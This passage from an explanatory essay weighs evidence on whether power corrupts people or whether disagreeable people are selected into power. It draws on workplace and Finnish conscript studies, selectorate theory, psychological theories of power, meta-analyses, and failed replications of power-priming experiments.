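Each of the four kinds of behaviour was associated with having more power. Extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less helpful, and did not differ reliably in the other two. Anderson and colleagues estimated that a person one standard deviation more disagreeable gained about 0.11 standard deviations of power through aggression and lost about 0.16 through unhelpfulness, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Intimidation does seem to help people gain power, but those who use it tend to lack the goodwill that would have helped them just as much.

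This explanation is less certain than the main finding. The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so power may have made some people aggressive, or given others more chances to be generous. The samples also leave out some of the people one might worry about most, because the first study excluded anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, and few graduates of any kind end up running a large company. The larger study's confidence interval also includes an advantage as big as the one Grijalva and colleagues found for narcissists.

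Even so, the two sets of results are consistent. In both, extraversion helps people gain power, and the nastier traits add little or nothing once extraversion is taken into account. Employers don't seem to prefer nasty people, but they don't filter them out either. Anderson and colleagues point out that disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as agreeable ones, which is a poor record given the damage disagreeable people can do in those positions.

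### Finnish conscripts who became politicians

Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that these findings are not directly about elections, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies. The best evidence on politicians comes from Finland, where the army gives nearly all conscripts a personality test at about 18. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025) matched the results with records of who later stood for office and who won. The test covers about 80% of Finnish men, who take it before they have any political career, so holding office cannot have changed their answers.

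The test has no measure of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, and captures agreeableness poorly. The closest thing to the opposite of a dark trait is dutifulness, a set of 18 statements about honesty and following social norms, such as whether the person would return the money if a shop gave them too much change. The test also measures leadership motivation, the wish to take charge and influence others. Average scores were:

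| Group of men | Dutifulness | Leadership motivation |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 10.89 | 14.65 |
| Local candidates who lost | 11.79 | 17.31 |
| Local councillors | 12.39 | 18.10 |
| Parliamentary candidates who lost | 12.34 | 19.28 |
| Members of parliament | 14.29 | 23.52 |
| Managers | 12.36 | 19.32 |
| Professionals, such as doctors and teachers | 12.49 | 17.75 |

Future politicians wanted to lead. By their own account, they were also more honest than other men, and those who won election were more honest than those who lost. Future councillors scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the population in dutifulness, and future members of parliament about 0.9. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 82% of future members of parliament were more dutiful than the average man.

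Some of this reflects education, since graduates of all kinds score higher. Managers were about as dutiful as professionals, many of whom have much less power over others. But dutifulness still predicted success in politics when Jokela and colleagues compared men with similar education, income, occupation and other test scores. About a quarter of candidates won, and those who scored a standard deviation higher on dutifulness were two to three percentage points more likely to win.

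Ambitious young men had a reason to fake honesty on the test, because the army uses it to help select officers. But the test also contains a scale that detects people trying to look too good. Future politicians scored only slightly higher on that scale than the rest, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Voters deserve some of the credit. Finnish parties list their candidates alphabetically and each voter picks one, so votes decide which of a party's candidates get its seats. In local elections, voters often have good information about candidates' character. In a 2017 survey, about half said they personally knew the candidate they had voted for, and fewer than 10% had learned of that candidate through a campaign. Parties, by contrast, seem to accept most reasonable people who want to stand.

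Local office in Finland is also a part-time job with little financial reward, so it may attract honest people for the same reason Danish public service does. This can't fully explain the results, because members of parliament are full-time professionals and scored even higher. The results may not hold in a country where office brings large bribes or where voters know candidates only from television, and they don't cover women, whom the army did not test.

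### Canada, Belgium and Switzerland

Results from other countries are more mixed, and the studies there measured broad personality traits in people who were already in politics. *Personality and political careers* (2020) compared 1,193 municipal candidates in two Canadian provinces with 1,665 other citizens. The candidates were more extraverted, more emotionally stable and more open to new experience. Among the candidates, those who were more open were slightly more likely to lose. None of these is a dark trait, and a preference for less open candidates has no obvious bearing on whether voters choose callous ones.

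In Belgium, elected officials who rated themselves lower on agreeableness in a ten-item personality questionnaire had received a larger share of their party's vote in the district, had spent more years in office, and were more likely to hold an elite position. By contrast, *Kinder and gentler ministers in consensus democracies?* (Flick Witzig and Vatter, 2022) studied every vacancy in Switzerland's seven-member government from 1982 to 2020 and found that more agreeable candidates had an advantage.

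Flick Witzig and Vatter attribute this to Switzerland's tradition of government by consensus. That can't be a complete explanation, because parties in Belgium's coalition governments also have to compromise. The method of election may matter more. The Swiss parliament elects ministers one at a time, and its members can reject a party's official nominee for someone they find easier to work with, as they have in about a fifth of elections since 1960. Belgian officials first have to attract votes from people who have mostly never met them, and strangers may notice a combative politician more easily.

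Neither result directly concerns dark traits. A disagreeable politician may be honest and enjoy arguing, and a skilled manipulator may take care to seem agreeable.

### Who keeps the post

Both selection and corruption can explain the Belgian finding about years in office. If 100 agreeable and 100 disagreeable politicians enter office together, and 60% of the agreeable ones and 80% of the disagreeable ones keep their seats at each election, about 22 agreeable and 51 disagreeable politicians remain after three elections. That makes 70% of the veterans disagreeable. The share is also 70% if both groups keep their seats at the same rate but four in ten of the agreeable politicians become disagreeable in office. As with the two invented towns, researchers can't use a single survey to tell these histories apart. They also can't rule out a third, in which older politicians were always less agreeable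 because they grew up in a rougher political culture.

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeable people are better at keeping power in workplaces than at gaining it. They may have trouble keeping it, since research from the Center for Creative Leadership, which studies managers, lists arrogance, bullying, betraying trust and excessive ambition among the reasons promising careers go wrong. Grijalva and colleagues cite this research, and the list resembles a description of a narcissist. Yet when they combined supervisors' ratings of how effective leaders were, the ratings were almost unrelated to narcissism, with a corrected correlation of 0.04. A supervisor who thinks a narcissistic manager is doing as well as anyone else has little reason to remove them. According to Landay and Harms, employees strongly dislike psychopathic bosses, but employees seldom choose who manages them.

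Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why it matters whose support a leader needs. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple two-candidate democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be a million party members and the winning coalition a hundred generals and officials.

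Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. A ruler with $100 million to spend can give each of a hundred generals $1 million. A president who needs five million voters could give each only $20, and would do better to spend the money on clinics if these are worth $50 to each voter. A ruler who spends the generals' share on clinics helps far more people but may lose power within the year.

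Supporters also have to consider what would happen to them under someone else. If the winning coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*, a supporter who helps a challenger to power has roughly a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. In a stripped-down version of the argument, the present ruler pays each supporter *b* a year, a challenger offers *c* in the first year, and supporters look *T* further years ahead. Supporters stay loyal if

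*b*(1 + *T*) ≥ *c* + *T* × *b* × *W*/*S*

With *T* = 9, a president who needs half the selectorate must pay about 18% of what the challenger offers. A dictator who needs a hundred people out of a million must pay only 10%, because a supporter who defects will almost certainly lose his place. The dictator can keep the difference or spend it to make rebellion more dangerous.

A small winning coalition therefore tends to remove rulers who won't pay off their cronies at the public's expense. If callous people find it easier to make these payments, dictators who last for decades will be more callous than those who fall early, even if no ruler's personality changes in office. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not measure personality. Their theory assumes that leaders of every kind want to stay in power, and a fairly decent ruler who fears being shot might pay the generals too.

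Their best-known illustration is Leopold II, who became king of the Belgians in 1865. In Belgium he depended on broad support and presided over social reforms and economic growth. From 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal property. There he depended on little more than an armed force and the agents who collected rubber for him, and they killed and mutilated people and took hostages to enforce their quotas. He ruled both countries at once for more than twenty years, so a change in his character cannot explain why he treated their people so differently.

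## Theories of how power changes the person who holds it

The corruption account requires that something about holding power changes how people think, feel or act, while the selection account doesn't require anyone to change. Psychologists have attributed the change to giving orders, to being surrounded by rewards, and to no longer depending on other people. An evolutionary conjecture is that people inherit a readiness to exploit power but can't detect it in themselves until they have some power.

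### Giving orders and taking the credit

The psychologist David Kipnis argued in the 1970s that using power changes the person who uses it. Suppose a warehouse manager threatens to cut the packers' shifts, and they pack faster. The manager never learns how hard they would have worked anyway, and can easily conclude that the threat made them work faster. The manager then takes credit for the packers' output and comes to believe they work only under pressure, which seems a good reason to threaten them again. Kipnis called these changes "the metamorphic effects of power". Festa stresses in *Leadership Style and Leader Perceptions of Subordinate Attributes* that they are unintended; in this example, the manager only wanted the orders packed. Sturm and Antonakis cite a 1972 experiment by Kipnis to support the claim that power usually makes people feel entitled.

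If Kipnis is right, two managers with the same authority should change by different amounts when one threatens and the other persuades. His theory would be weakened if managers who rarely used their authority came to look down on their staff just as much. Contempt could also come first, because a manager who already thinks the packers are lazy is more likely to threaten them. To rule this out, researchers have to randomly assign who gets the means to threaten. The manager's low opinion is also sometimes accurate, as when the packers really do slow down whenever the threats stop.

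### Living among rewards

Most recent research on power starts from approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). It assumes that people have one mental system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. Powerful people can get more money, praise and opportunity, and fewer people can punish them, so their reward system is more active. They notice rewards, feel good, judge by quick impressions and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats, so their threat system is more active. They feel worse, watch for danger, think more carefully and hold back.

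Keltner and colleagues supported this with findings from many settings. Powerful people took second helpings more readily, ate more messily, and interrupted, teased and flirted more. US Supreme Court justices who wrote for a minority of the court reasoned in more complex ways than those who wrote for a unanimous court. A more ordinary explanation for the finding about justices is that a justice who disagrees with colleagues has to answer their arguments.

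Keltner and colleagues' theory predicts that power makes people more likely to behave inappropriately (a corruption account) and that it makes their behaviour depend more on their own traits and less on the situation (an amplification account). Both effects would make a rude manager ruder, but they would push a considerate manager in opposite directions, and it is unclear which would be stronger. The theory also predicts that power loosens restraint less when its holders have to answer for their actions or might lose their position.

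Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, accepts that power activates the approach system but doubts that pleasure and reward have much to do with it. In experiments, powerful people were more willing to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one immediately, while people with overactive reward systems tend to take the smaller one. Managers surveyed in 15 countries ranked the growth of the business as their most important goal. Guinote's theory is that power makes people pursue whatever goal is on their mind with more energy and ignore what doesn't serve it. For example, a hungry person with power eats more, and a manager with a sales target works harder to meet it.

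If power mainly makes people more eager for rewards, we should worry about greed and harassment. If it instead narrows their attention to a goal, they may do as much damage without wanting anything for themselves, because they stop noticing how their pursuit of the goal harms other people.

### Not needing other people

Magee and Smith argue in *The social distance theory of power* that the person who depends less on the other feels more distant. For example, a landlord with forty flats hardly notices losing a tenant, and so can ignore the tenant's moods and wishes. The tenant could lose a home, and has to keep track of the landlord's. This distance affects how easily tenants can sway the landlord, and how readily the landlord works out what they are thinking and responds to their feelings. Distance also makes people think more abstractly, so the landlord thinks of unpaid rent as arrears,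 while a neighbour would think of a family that has had a bad month. Magee and Smith expect abstract thinking to also affect how closely people act on their values, so the moral result would depend on what those values are.

There is some evidence for the abstract thinking. In a memory experiment that Guinote describes, participants in the powerful condition focused more on the gist of the words they had seen. There is less evidence for the distance itself. In *Power Increases Social Distance*, Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) noted that many researchers had used distance to explain the effects of power but few had tested whether power produces it. They ran five experiments and concluded that it does. In *Psychological Power Increases the Desire for Social Distance*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found that feeling powerful made people want more distance from others but feel closer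 to them. That feeling of closeness counts against Magee and Smith's theory, in which powerful people feel more distant.

Powerful people can also be attentive to others. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, had people role-play an e-mail exchange in which some participants made the decisions and others depended on them. In two studies, the powerful participants were better at telling the powerless ones apart as individuals. In a third, this advantage weakened when their task made them feel responsible to the organisation. Guinote's theory explains this more easily than social distance theory does, because the decision-makers paid attention to people when their task focused on people.

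### An inherited readiness to exploit power

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that people may act for a sincere, public-spirited reason, and that acting then triggers other inherited tendencies that benefit themselves. His main example is revolution. Among our ancestors, a chief who took several wives and gave his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But nobody would have backed a rebel who promised to do this, and people don't lie well enough to hide such a plan reliably. The most successful rebels would therefore have been those who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's good. Once in charge, they would enjoy power and feel they deserved some reward.

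Good intentions offer no protection, because sincerity is part of this mechanism. The conjecture also falls between the corruption and amplification accounts. As in the amplification account, the tendency exists before a person gains power, but nearly everyone has it and would honestly deny it.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the important objection that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal, and that their members act together against anyone who gets too far above the rest. Suppose a greedy chief could expect two extra surviving children if he got away with it, and three fewer if the band killed him or drove him out. Greed would then increase his expected number of surviving children only if the risk of punishment was below 40%. Keltner et al. (2008) also reasoned from primate hierarchies but proposed a model of "reciprocal influence", in which subordinates constrain the powerful. Other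 evolutionary theorists, whose work Guinote reviews, think that leadership arose because it helped groups to keep the peace and decide where to move. Evolutionary reasoning alone can therefore lead to either conclusion, that leaders exploit the group or that they serve it.

The historical cases fit only partly. Stalin used his power to gain more power and destroy supposed enemies, and spent comparatively little of it on the luxuries and family favours we would expect from the story. A rebel who turns tyrant may also have been lying about their intentions from the start. A better test would measure people's intentions first and then assign power at random. If people with good intentions mostly kept them once in power, the conjecture would be wrong as a claim about nearly everyone.

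### How long the changes would last

Approach-inhibition theory and social distance theory attribute the changes to a person's circumstances, so the changes should fade once the rewards stop or the landlord needs the tenants' goodwill. Kipnis's theory predicts longer-lasting changes. The manager's low opinion of the packers and habit of threatening people could easily outlast the job, but neither need affect how the manager treats friends. On Yudkowsky's conjecture, the underlying disposition is permanent but the behaviour depends on having power, so a deposed chief might sincerely become an idealist again.

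None of these theories directly predicts that power permanently raises a person's level of psychopathy or sadism. Kipnis comes closest to predicting a rise in narcissism, because the managers in his account credit themselves with other people's work. The other theories predict a lasting trait only if one also assumes that a state repeated often enough becomes part of a person's character.

Foulk and colleagues tested such a state from day to day in a field experiment with 108 managers and leaders. Over ten workdays, the participants did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful on half the days and a neutral exercise on the others. The researchers compared how each manager treated colleagues on the two kinds of day, and describe their findings as largely in line with Acton. Neither selection nor structural power can explain the differences, because the comparison was within the same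 person, who had the same job on all ten days. However, a change that comes and goes with a daily exercise is a temporary state.

Whether power produces a temporary state or a lasting trait may matter little to subordinates while their manager stays in the job, because a state that returns every working day for twenty years does as much harm as a trait. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because rotating people out of office would end a state but might come too late for a trait.

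### The evidence from 813 samples

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples and 269,534 participants in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was linked to more attention to rewards, quicker and more automatic thinking, more positive feelings and less restrained behaviour. Its links to less attention to threats, less deliberate thinking, fewer negative feelings and less holding back were weaker, so having power seems to encourage action more than it removes inhibitions.

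Sabey and colleagues also estimated how power comes to affect behaviour. Attention, thought and feeling all played a part, but feeling accounted for most of the effect. So a manager who interrupts a subordinate probably does it because they feel confident, not because they have worked out that it is safe. Tyler Sabey, the lead author, said in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* that researchers, himself included, had previously thought of power mainly in terms of cognition. If power acts mainly through feelings, its typical effect is more like a mood than a new set of beliefs, which again suggests that the effect is temporary.

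Selection could produce much of the same pattern. Anderson and colleagues found that people who were extraverted as students had more power 14 years later. Extraverts tend to be cheerful and assertive, so even if power changed nobody, powerful people would on average feel better and act more boldly. Combining many surveys does not remove this problem. The estimate for feelings is also harder to interpret when people rate both their own mood and their influence over others, because someone in good spirits may rate both highly.

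Having many studies does not protect against publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not others. Suppose power has a small true effect, *d* = 0.2, and every experiment has 50 people in each group. An observed effect must then be at least about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant positive results, the average published effect will be about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect, and running more such experiments would not lower it.

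In a smaller meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) quantified the behavioural part of the theory by combining 245 samples from Chinese and English research. To reduce publication bias, they included dissertations, which students have to finish whatever they find. They also calculated how many unseen studies with no effect it would take to make each result non-significant. By their rule of thumb, a result from *k* samples is safe if that number exceeds 5*k* + 10. For the overall link between power and bold behaviour, based on 193 samples, the number was 8,620, far above the threshold of 975. This makes it unlikely that the link is zero but gives little indication of whether the published studies exaggerate its size.

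### Why bolder does not mean worse

Approach, in the theory's sense, covers anything people do in pursuit of a reward or an opportunity. Blowing the whistle on a fraud counts, and so does committing one. Wei and Jiao had four psychologists sort 61 kinds of behaviour into bold and restrained. They then divided bold behaviour by whether it harms other people's interests, and restrained behaviour into caring for others and passively withdrawing. After correction for measurement error, the correlations with power were:

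| Behaviour | Examples | Correlation with power | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, socially acceptable | Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Bold, harmful | Dishonesty, aggression, abusive management | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Restrained, caring | Helping, donating, self-sacrifice | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Restrained, withdrawn | Silence, avoidance, compliance | −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.16 |

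Power was linked about equally to acceptable and harmful forms of boldness. If scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average power are also above average in acceptable bold behaviour, and about 56% are above average in harmful bold behaviour, compared with 50% for each if there were no relationship. Among restrained behaviours, the main difference was that powerful people kept quiet and went along with others less. The link with helping was close to zero, although Sabey said in the W. P. Carey School of Business article that people with power are more likely to help others.

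A study can support approach-inhibition theory without providing evidence of moral decline. To show moral decline, it would have to find that harmful behaviour rose more than boldness in general, or that people started doing things they used to think wrong. A newly promoted engineer who argues more in meetings and takes bigger risks fits the theory but may be as honest as before. The labels are also morally neutral. Wei and Jiao's scheme, for example, classes perspective-taking as bold and helping as restrained.

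The result in the second row of the table is still bad, because a manager's better ideas don't make up for the harm to employees the manager bullies. Sabey lists aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment among the behaviours linked to power, and compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies that would normally be there. This is the amplification account, but similar averages for good and bad behaviour don't establish it, because they would look the same if power made each person somewhat more helpful and somewhat more aggressive.

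The correlation between power and harmful bold behaviour also varies widely between settings. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.51, so more powerful people behave better than the less powerful in some settings and much worse in others.

### Holding power and feeling powerful

Wei and Jiao also separated structural power from the sense of power:

| Kind of power | Correlation with bold behaviour | Correlation with restrained behaviour |
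|---|---|---|
| Structural power | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
| Sense of power | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

People who felt powerful held back less, as the theory predicts. People in powerful positions held back slightly more. The two kinds of power are related, with a correlation of 0.42, so part of what a high post does is to make its holder feel powerful. To find what is left, Wei and Jiao compared people with the same sense of power. Their model used slightly weaker correlations with restrained behaviour, 0.077 for structural power and −0.140 for the sense of power. From these one can work out that

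β = (0.077 + 0.424 × 0.140) / (1 − 0.424²) ≈ 0.17

where β is the change in restrained behaviour, in standard deviations, when structural power rises by one standard deviation and the sense of power stays the same. By raising the sense of power, a higher post lowers restrained behaviour by about 0.09. By every other route, it raises it by about 0.17. For bold behaviour almost nothing is left over, so a high post seems to make people bolder only if it makes them feel powerful.

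In a preprint of the study, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024), Wei and Jiao suggest that people who hold power without noticing it may feel powerless and become cautious. A simpler explanation is that restrained behaviour includes helping and self-sacrifice, which are part of many senior jobs. A head teacher who stays late to help a new colleague would score higher on restrained behaviour without being timid. The result also comes from only five samples. Fifteen missing studies with no effect would be enough to make it non-significant, and Wei and Jiao's rule requires that number to be 35.

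The much stronger evidence on the sense of power includes power priming, and later researchers failed to replicate some well-known priming results. The link between feeling powerful and acting boldly also varies by culture, and was stronger in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. On the index that Wei and Jiao used, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and by their estimate this gap would make the correlation about 0.16 higher in China.

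Guinote reviews evidence that feeling insecure does not make rulers gentler, even if the sense of power is what loosens restraint. Teachers and other caregivers who feel powerless despite their authority are more agitated, less effective and quicker to punish. People whose power is unstable also feel threatened and tend to respond by asserting it more harshly.

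## Experiments on empathy and perspective-taking, and their replications

The best-known laboratory evidence that power changes people concerns two different abilities. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks, and empathic concern is feeling for another person in distress. A successful con artist, for example, understands what his victims are thinking but feels little concern for them. If power only made people worse at perspective-taking, they would misjudge others more often but might be just as sorry afterwards.

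### The recall task

Most of these experiments use power priming, usually through a recall task that Adam Galinsky and colleagues introduced in 2003. Researchers randomly assign people to write about a time when they had power over someone else (the high-power group) or a time when someone had power over them (the low-power group). Some studies add a neutral group, which writes about something ordinary, such as the previous day. The instructions define power as controlling whether another person gets something they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. Everyone then does a second task that is supposed to look unrelated. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which a fan blew cold air in participants' faces, and those who had written about having power were more likely to move it.

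The writing task is cheap, quick and popular. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which more than half of the power manipulations relied on priming. But writing about babysitting a cousin gives participants no control over anyone's pay or freedom, so the essay can change at most their sense of power.

### The letter E and the sarcastic e-mail

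The most famous use of the recall task is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld. In Experiment 1, participants wrote their essays and then drew a capital E on their foreheads. People who imagine how the letter will look to an onlooker draw it so that the onlooker can read it, while those who don't tend to draw it so that it looks backwards to the onlooker. About 33% of the high-power group drew the E backwards, compared with 12% of the low-power group.

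Study 2a tested the same idea with a story. Forty-two undergraduates did the recall task and two filler tasks, then read about going to a fancy restaurant with a colleague, on the recommendation of the colleague's friend. The meal was poor, and the colleague then e-mailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had not heard about the meal and had no reason to suspect it. Students who assumed the friend would notice the sarcasm were confusing their own knowledge with the friend's. The high-power group made this mistake more (*d* = 0.77).

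The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41, so the true effect could have been anywhere from negligible to very large. With about 21 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.62. If the true effect were 0.2, only about 9% of experiments this size would detect it, and those that did would exaggerate it at least threefold.

### Many Labs 3

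*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated Study 2a with about seventy times as many people. The project mainly tested whether psychology experiments give different results at the end of a semester, when students are tired. The team tested ten published effects, including this one, at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and Galinsky and Inesi were among those who helped.

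| | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 2,969 |
| Expected sincerity, high-power group | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Expected sincerity, low-power group | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Effect size *d* | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.12 to 1.41 | −0.04 to 0.10 |

Higher scores mean that participants expected the friend to take the message as more sincere, which is the better answer. At the original effect size, about 78% of the low-power group would score above the high-power group's average. That figure would be 54% at the top of the replication's interval, and 50% if power made no difference. The replication therefore rules out any effect of this essay on this task large enough to worry about.

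The high-power groups in the two experiments had almost the same average. The original low-power group, which had only about 21 students, did unusually well, but the second experiment did not reproduce that result. Those students may have done well by chance. Even if the original difference was real, it might have arisen because powerlessness made them more careful about what the friend knew.

Ebersole and colleagues also checked whether the replication might have missed a real effect. Results varied between the 21 samples no more than expected by chance, and only one sample showed a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. Neither the task's position in the session nor the length of participants' essays made a difference. More than a third of participants failed a difficult test of whether they were reading the instructions, but those who passed did not show a reliably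 different effect. Participants also showed the Stroop effect (*d* = 0.88), in which people are slower to name the colour of a word when the word names another colour, so they were evidently paying enough attention for a strong effect to appear.

Only three of the ten original effects replicated. The checks on task order are evidence against the explanation that something about the procedure weakens effects in general. Ebersole and colleagues say only that they found no effect with these samples, materials and procedures, and that a different test of the same theory might find one.

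They did not test the drawing of the letter E, for which the evidence is thinner. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated that experiment in person and ran a similar one online with Americans and Britons, reporting the results in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The pooled odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. This ratio compares the odds of drawing the E one way in the two groups and equals 1 if power makes no difference.

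The original percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6. The poster may have measured the replication's ratio in the opposite direction, but inverting it gives an interval of 0.75 to 1.82, so an effect as large as the original looks very unlikely either way. A smaller effect remains possible. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 3 as the only replication of the 2006 paper and records it as a failure. The letter-on-the-forehead experiment, probably the best-known part of the paper, therefore still lacks a large published test.

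### Listening to someone who is suffering

These failed tests of perspective-taking would matter less if power clearly reduced concern for others. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (*Power, Distress, and Compassion*, 2008) tested this with 118 students, without priming. They sat pairs of strangers about two feet apart and asked each person to spend five minutes describing something from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. After each story, both people rated their own feelings, and the listener also rated how distressed the speaker had seemed.

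Before the conversations, the students had answered the questionnaire on the sense of power, with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". Among listeners who felt less powerful, each standard deviation of additional distress in the speaker raised the listener's own distress by 0.36 standard deviations and compassion by 0.31. Among listeners who felt powerful, the figures were −0.02 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Independent coders rated the stories told to the powerful listeners as slightly more intense, so milder stories do not explain the difference.

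Van Kleef and colleagues also recorded how the listeners' heart rates varied with their breathing, because this variation tends to increase when people calm themselves down. It increased as the speaker became more distressed, but only in the powerful listeners. They seem to have been regulating their emotions when the speaker was most upset.

The powerful listeners did not seem to be worse at noticing distress. The correlation between speakers' reported distress and listeners' estimates of it was 0.22 among the more powerful half and 0.24 among the rest. Both correlations are low. With about 59 listeners in each half, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.37 either way, so this is weak evidence that the groups were equally perceptive. A clearer difference was that powerful listeners were less interested in becoming friends with the speaker, and speakers felt less connected to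 them. After Van Kleef and colleagues accounted for this lack of interest, a speaker's distress no longer had a distinct effect on the listeners who felt less powerful. This supports the idea that people respond to suffering partly because they want something from the relationship, even if only company.

This pattern is closer to callousness than misreading an e-mail is. But nobody assigned these students to feel powerful. People who don't get upset by others' troubles may find it easier to get their way, and so feel powerful. People who dominate conversations may also be less compassionate for reasons that began in childhood. The study shows that students who feel more powerful tend to be less compassionate, which the selection and corruption accounts predict equally well.

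*Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) again used random assignment, this time to look for an effect of power on motor resonance, the tendency of similar brain networks to become active when we do something and when we watch someone else do it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes the procedure. Participants wrote an essay about having power, lacking power or the previous day, and then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. During the video, the researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull, to measure how strongly the brain areas that control movement responded.

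The high-power group showed less motor resonance than the low-power group. The hand in the video was not in pain, and mirroring its movement requires no concern for its owner, so the result does not establish the loss of empathy that journalists reported. The experiment suggests that the essays changed something about how people process what they see. It would need a large replication to support anything more.

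### Missing control groups

Many experiments on power have no control group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles. In 257 of them (64.4%), researchers compared high power only with low power. In just 68, they compared both with a control group. In another 71, they compared only high power with a control group, and in the remaining three, only low power.

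Without a neutral group, a difference between high-power and low-power groups may come from high power, low power or both. Among studies that compared only high with low power and discussed their results separately, researchers attributed the difference to high power in more than half and to low power in 6.2%. This is a serious mistake when asking whether power corrupts, because if powerlessness makes people watch others closely and power has no effect, a manager promoted from an ordinary job to a senior one would be no worse than before.

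In a preliminary test by Khademi and colleagues, people wrote an essay and rated how powerful they felt at that moment, out of 7. The average rating was 5.16 for those who wrote about having power, 3.94 for those who wrote about going to the grocery store, and 2.56 for those who wrote about being in someone else's power. More than half of the gap between the high-power and low-power groups came from the low-power essay making people feel less powerful.

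Without a control group, a study can also miss an effect. Schaerer and colleagues argue that people at both ends of an unequal relationship may think more about what they can get out of it than equals do. In their experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power but were just as likely to objectify others, or treat them as tools. If both kinds of essay had made participants in Many Labs 3 equally self-absorbed, the two groups would not have differed. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the replication could not have detected it.

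### Guessing the aim

The problem that Sturm and Antonakis raised, in which participants guess a study's aim and play along, is called a demand effect. Khademi and colleagues measured how often people could guess the aim in an online experiment with more than 1,600 participants. Some did the recall task. Others either handed out lottery tickets to five strangers, which gave them real but modest power, or watched someone else do it. The lottery instructions never mentioned power. Half of the participants in each version then rated how powerful they felt, a question researchers often use to check that their manipulation worked.

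Everyone then completed three measures of risk-taking, because earlier researchers had found that power makes people take more risks. At the end, participants tried to pick the topic of the study from a list of 18 and say what the researchers expected to find. The percentages who got both right were:

| | Without the question about feeling powerful | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out or observing lottery tickets | 7% | 32% |
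| Recall task | 33% | 46% |

The list probably prompted some people to make a guess they would not otherwise have made. When Khademi and colleagues first asked an open question about the aim, only 11% of those who had done the recall task and 3% of the others answered correctly. The true rate is probably between the open-question and list results. Experience also helped. A quarter of those who did the recall task said they had met such tasks before, and 47% of them picked the right hypothesis, compared with 37% of the newcomers.

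Participants who guess a study's aim may not act on it. Power slightly raised the risk-taking that people reported when nothing depended on their answer, but it had no detectable effect when they could win or lose money by inflating a virtual balloon that might burst, or by choosing between a lottery and a sure payment. This pattern would be expected if people were trying to please the researchers, since doing so could lose them money only in the gambles. However, the effect was not reliably larger in the versions where more people guessed the aim. Khademi and colleagues showed that participants in the recall task could play along, but found only weak evidence that they do.

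Participants in empathy studies who want to act like a typical powerful person can easily report less sympathy, but they would have more trouble changing how their brains respond to a magnetic pulse. The risk that participants are playing a role therefore depends on what researchers measured.

### Power poses, golf and invented data

Researchers have also had trouble replicating other findings about feeling powerful. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that holding an expansive posture, or "power pose", changed people's hormone levels and made them take more risks. According to Khademi and colleagues, replications found that the poses made people say they felt more powerful but affected neither the stress hormone cortisol nor risk-taking. These results are a reason for caution about the field, but they do not directly test the effects of writing essays about power, let alone of holding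 it.

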